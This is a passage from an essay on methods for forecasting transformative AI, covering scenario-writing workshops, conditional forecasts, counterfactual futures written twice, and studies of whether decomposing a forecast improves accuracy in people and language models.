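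These answers recover two of the lost uses of a tree. Suppose a reader's median is 2036 before the story begins, 2035 after the first stage, 2034 after the second and 2029 after the third. The reader has shown in advance how they would update, and that something in the third stage affects their forecast most. If another reader's median moves most after the first stage, the two know where to start their discussion.

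A whole stage is too specific to serve as a node, because no future will match it in every detail. The readers still have to work out which event moved their forecast. They also have forecasts only for the case where the story comes true, but if they forecast a probability instead of a median date, they can calculate the other case. If an event has a 30% chance and would raise a forecast from 50% to 70%, its absence must lower the forecast to

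(0.5 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.7 = 0.41.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers suggested that a future workshop might focus much more on writing. Lifland thought the workshop's main benefit was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do.

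A later version for a student AI safety group began with two hours of reading and discussion, followed by four hours of alternating silent writing and talking. The organizers dropped the conditional forecasts and thought the session was better for it. They added forecasts of AI's scores on seven benchmarks, though they later thought about three would have been enough. The benchmark forecasts gave participants an early test of their accuracy, but without the conditional forecasts they had no record of how they would update. Neither workshop measured whether writing stories made forecasts more accurate.

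### Writing each future twice

Tags can be badly misleading about the effects of a policy. Suppose eight of the 50 futures contain a treaty limiting AI, and transformative AI arrives by 2050 in six of those eight. The forecast is 75% with a treaty and 45% (19 of 42) without one, so it looks as if treaties speed AI up. More likely, governments in these futures sign treaties only when transformative AI is already close.

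Records of real events have the same limitation. As Ni and colleagues point out in their study of language models, a log of what happened isn't enough to establish the effect of an action nobody took. With imagined futures, the forecaster can supply the missing case by writing a history up to the moment of the decision, then continuing it twice, once with the treaty and once without.

Suppose they do this for 20 histories that run to 2030. Transformative AI arrives by 2050 in 12 of them without the treaty and in seven with it, and there is no history in which it arrives by then only with the treaty. They would estimate that the treaty lowers the probability by 25 percentage points, with a typical error of about 10 points. If they instead compared 20 futures with the treaty to 20 unrelated futures without it, the typical error would be about 15 points, because some of the difference would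 come from the different histories.

This method serves the same purpose as a policy node in a tree and has the same weakness. The forecaster determines the treaty's effect by writing the continuations, so a forecaster who thinks treaties never work will find that this one has no effect.

### Does breaking a forecast into parts make it more accurate?

Fixed questions could be useful for updating forecasts and arguing about them even if they didn't improve accuracy. But people often recommend breaking up a forecast because they expect the result to be more accurate. For example, the forecaster with the best accuracy score over several months of a small RAND tournament describes his approach in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* as decomposition. His success is weak evidence that decomposition improves accuracy, because many less successful forecasters may do the same.

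The most informative experiment on people is MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The participants made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. This table shows six of them, with the typical factor by which people were too high or too low:

| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when estimated in parts |
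|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Estimating quantities from their parts improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend the method when people are very uncertain about an extreme number and know more about its parts. People disagreed as much about each part of the immigration estimate as about the total, so splitting it only gave them more chances to be wrong. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

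A forecast of transformative AI meets only some of these conditions. It is very uncertain, but a probability near 50% is not extreme. Forecasters may know more about chip supply than about transformative AI, but it is less clear that they know more about whether AI will automate research. Forecasters who misjudge the general pace of AI progress will also tend to err in the same direction on every part of the forecast. The method looks more promising for very small probabilities, such as the chance of extinction in a given year, which people find hard to judge directly.

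Other research on people is sparse. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review, which found that researchers had rarely compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. When they had, estimating trends, seasonal patterns and special events separately improved forecasts of data series, but these are quite different from one-off events. A reader of the article commented that people who have to split up a forecast also think about it for longer, so any benefit may come from the extra effort.

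The same problem affects early tests on language models. niplav (2024) had GPT-4 forecast 100 Metaculus questions, either directly or by listing necessary conditions and multiplying their probabilities. The average logarithmic score was −0.439 for direct forecasts and −0.206 for multiplied ones, where closer to zero is better. niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result. But GPT-4 had to give its direct forecasts as a number with no explanation, while it could reason before giving the multiplied ones. Multiplying also tends to lower probabilities, which helps on Metaculus because only about 30% of its yes-or-no questions resolve as yes.

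Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a plain request on 100 questions and four models. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and these models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

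| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Break the question into time periods | −0.008 | No |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 | No |
| Make a rough estimate from components | +0.008 | No |
| Give odds conditional on related events | +0.023 | Yes, worse |
| Reason by updating probabilities | +0.030 | Yes, worse |

The prompt for conditional odds comes from a second experiment, which added two models. This prompt is the closest to a scenario tree. The model names two or three related statements and gives new odds for the outcome if each one is true. It doesn't give the odds if they are false, or the probability of the statements themselves, so it can't combine its answers with the chain rule. The prompt may simply lead the model to generate reasons for a "yes", since the average forecast with it was 50%, higher than the overall average for any of the models.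 The test shows that a badly designed set of conditional questions can make forecasts worse, but it doesn't show how a complete tree would perform. The models are also old.

A newer test by Bosse and colleagues gave better results. They had an AI agent write three to five informative subquestions for each of 500 of their automatically generated questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used this work in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions. Those forecasts also drew on more research, some of which the agents did two days later, so the subquestions may not explain all of the improvement.

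The improvement came entirely from better calibration, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Better calibration would still be valuable for a single forecast about 2050, because the main worry is that the probability is too high or too low.

Adding more questions doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) shows mathematically that splitting a forecast always helps in some cases, never helps in others, and sometimes helps only near an ideal number of questions. Which case applies depends on how informative the questions are and how accurately people can answer them, and both can change as the number of questions grows.

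niplav suggested that four people could test the method on themselves with 70 forecasts in under six hours. That would detect only a very large effect. If the benefit for people is as small as the one Bosse and colleagues measured, a reliable test would need roughly 1,500 questions. At 20 minutes per forecast, answering each question both ways would take about 1,000 hours.
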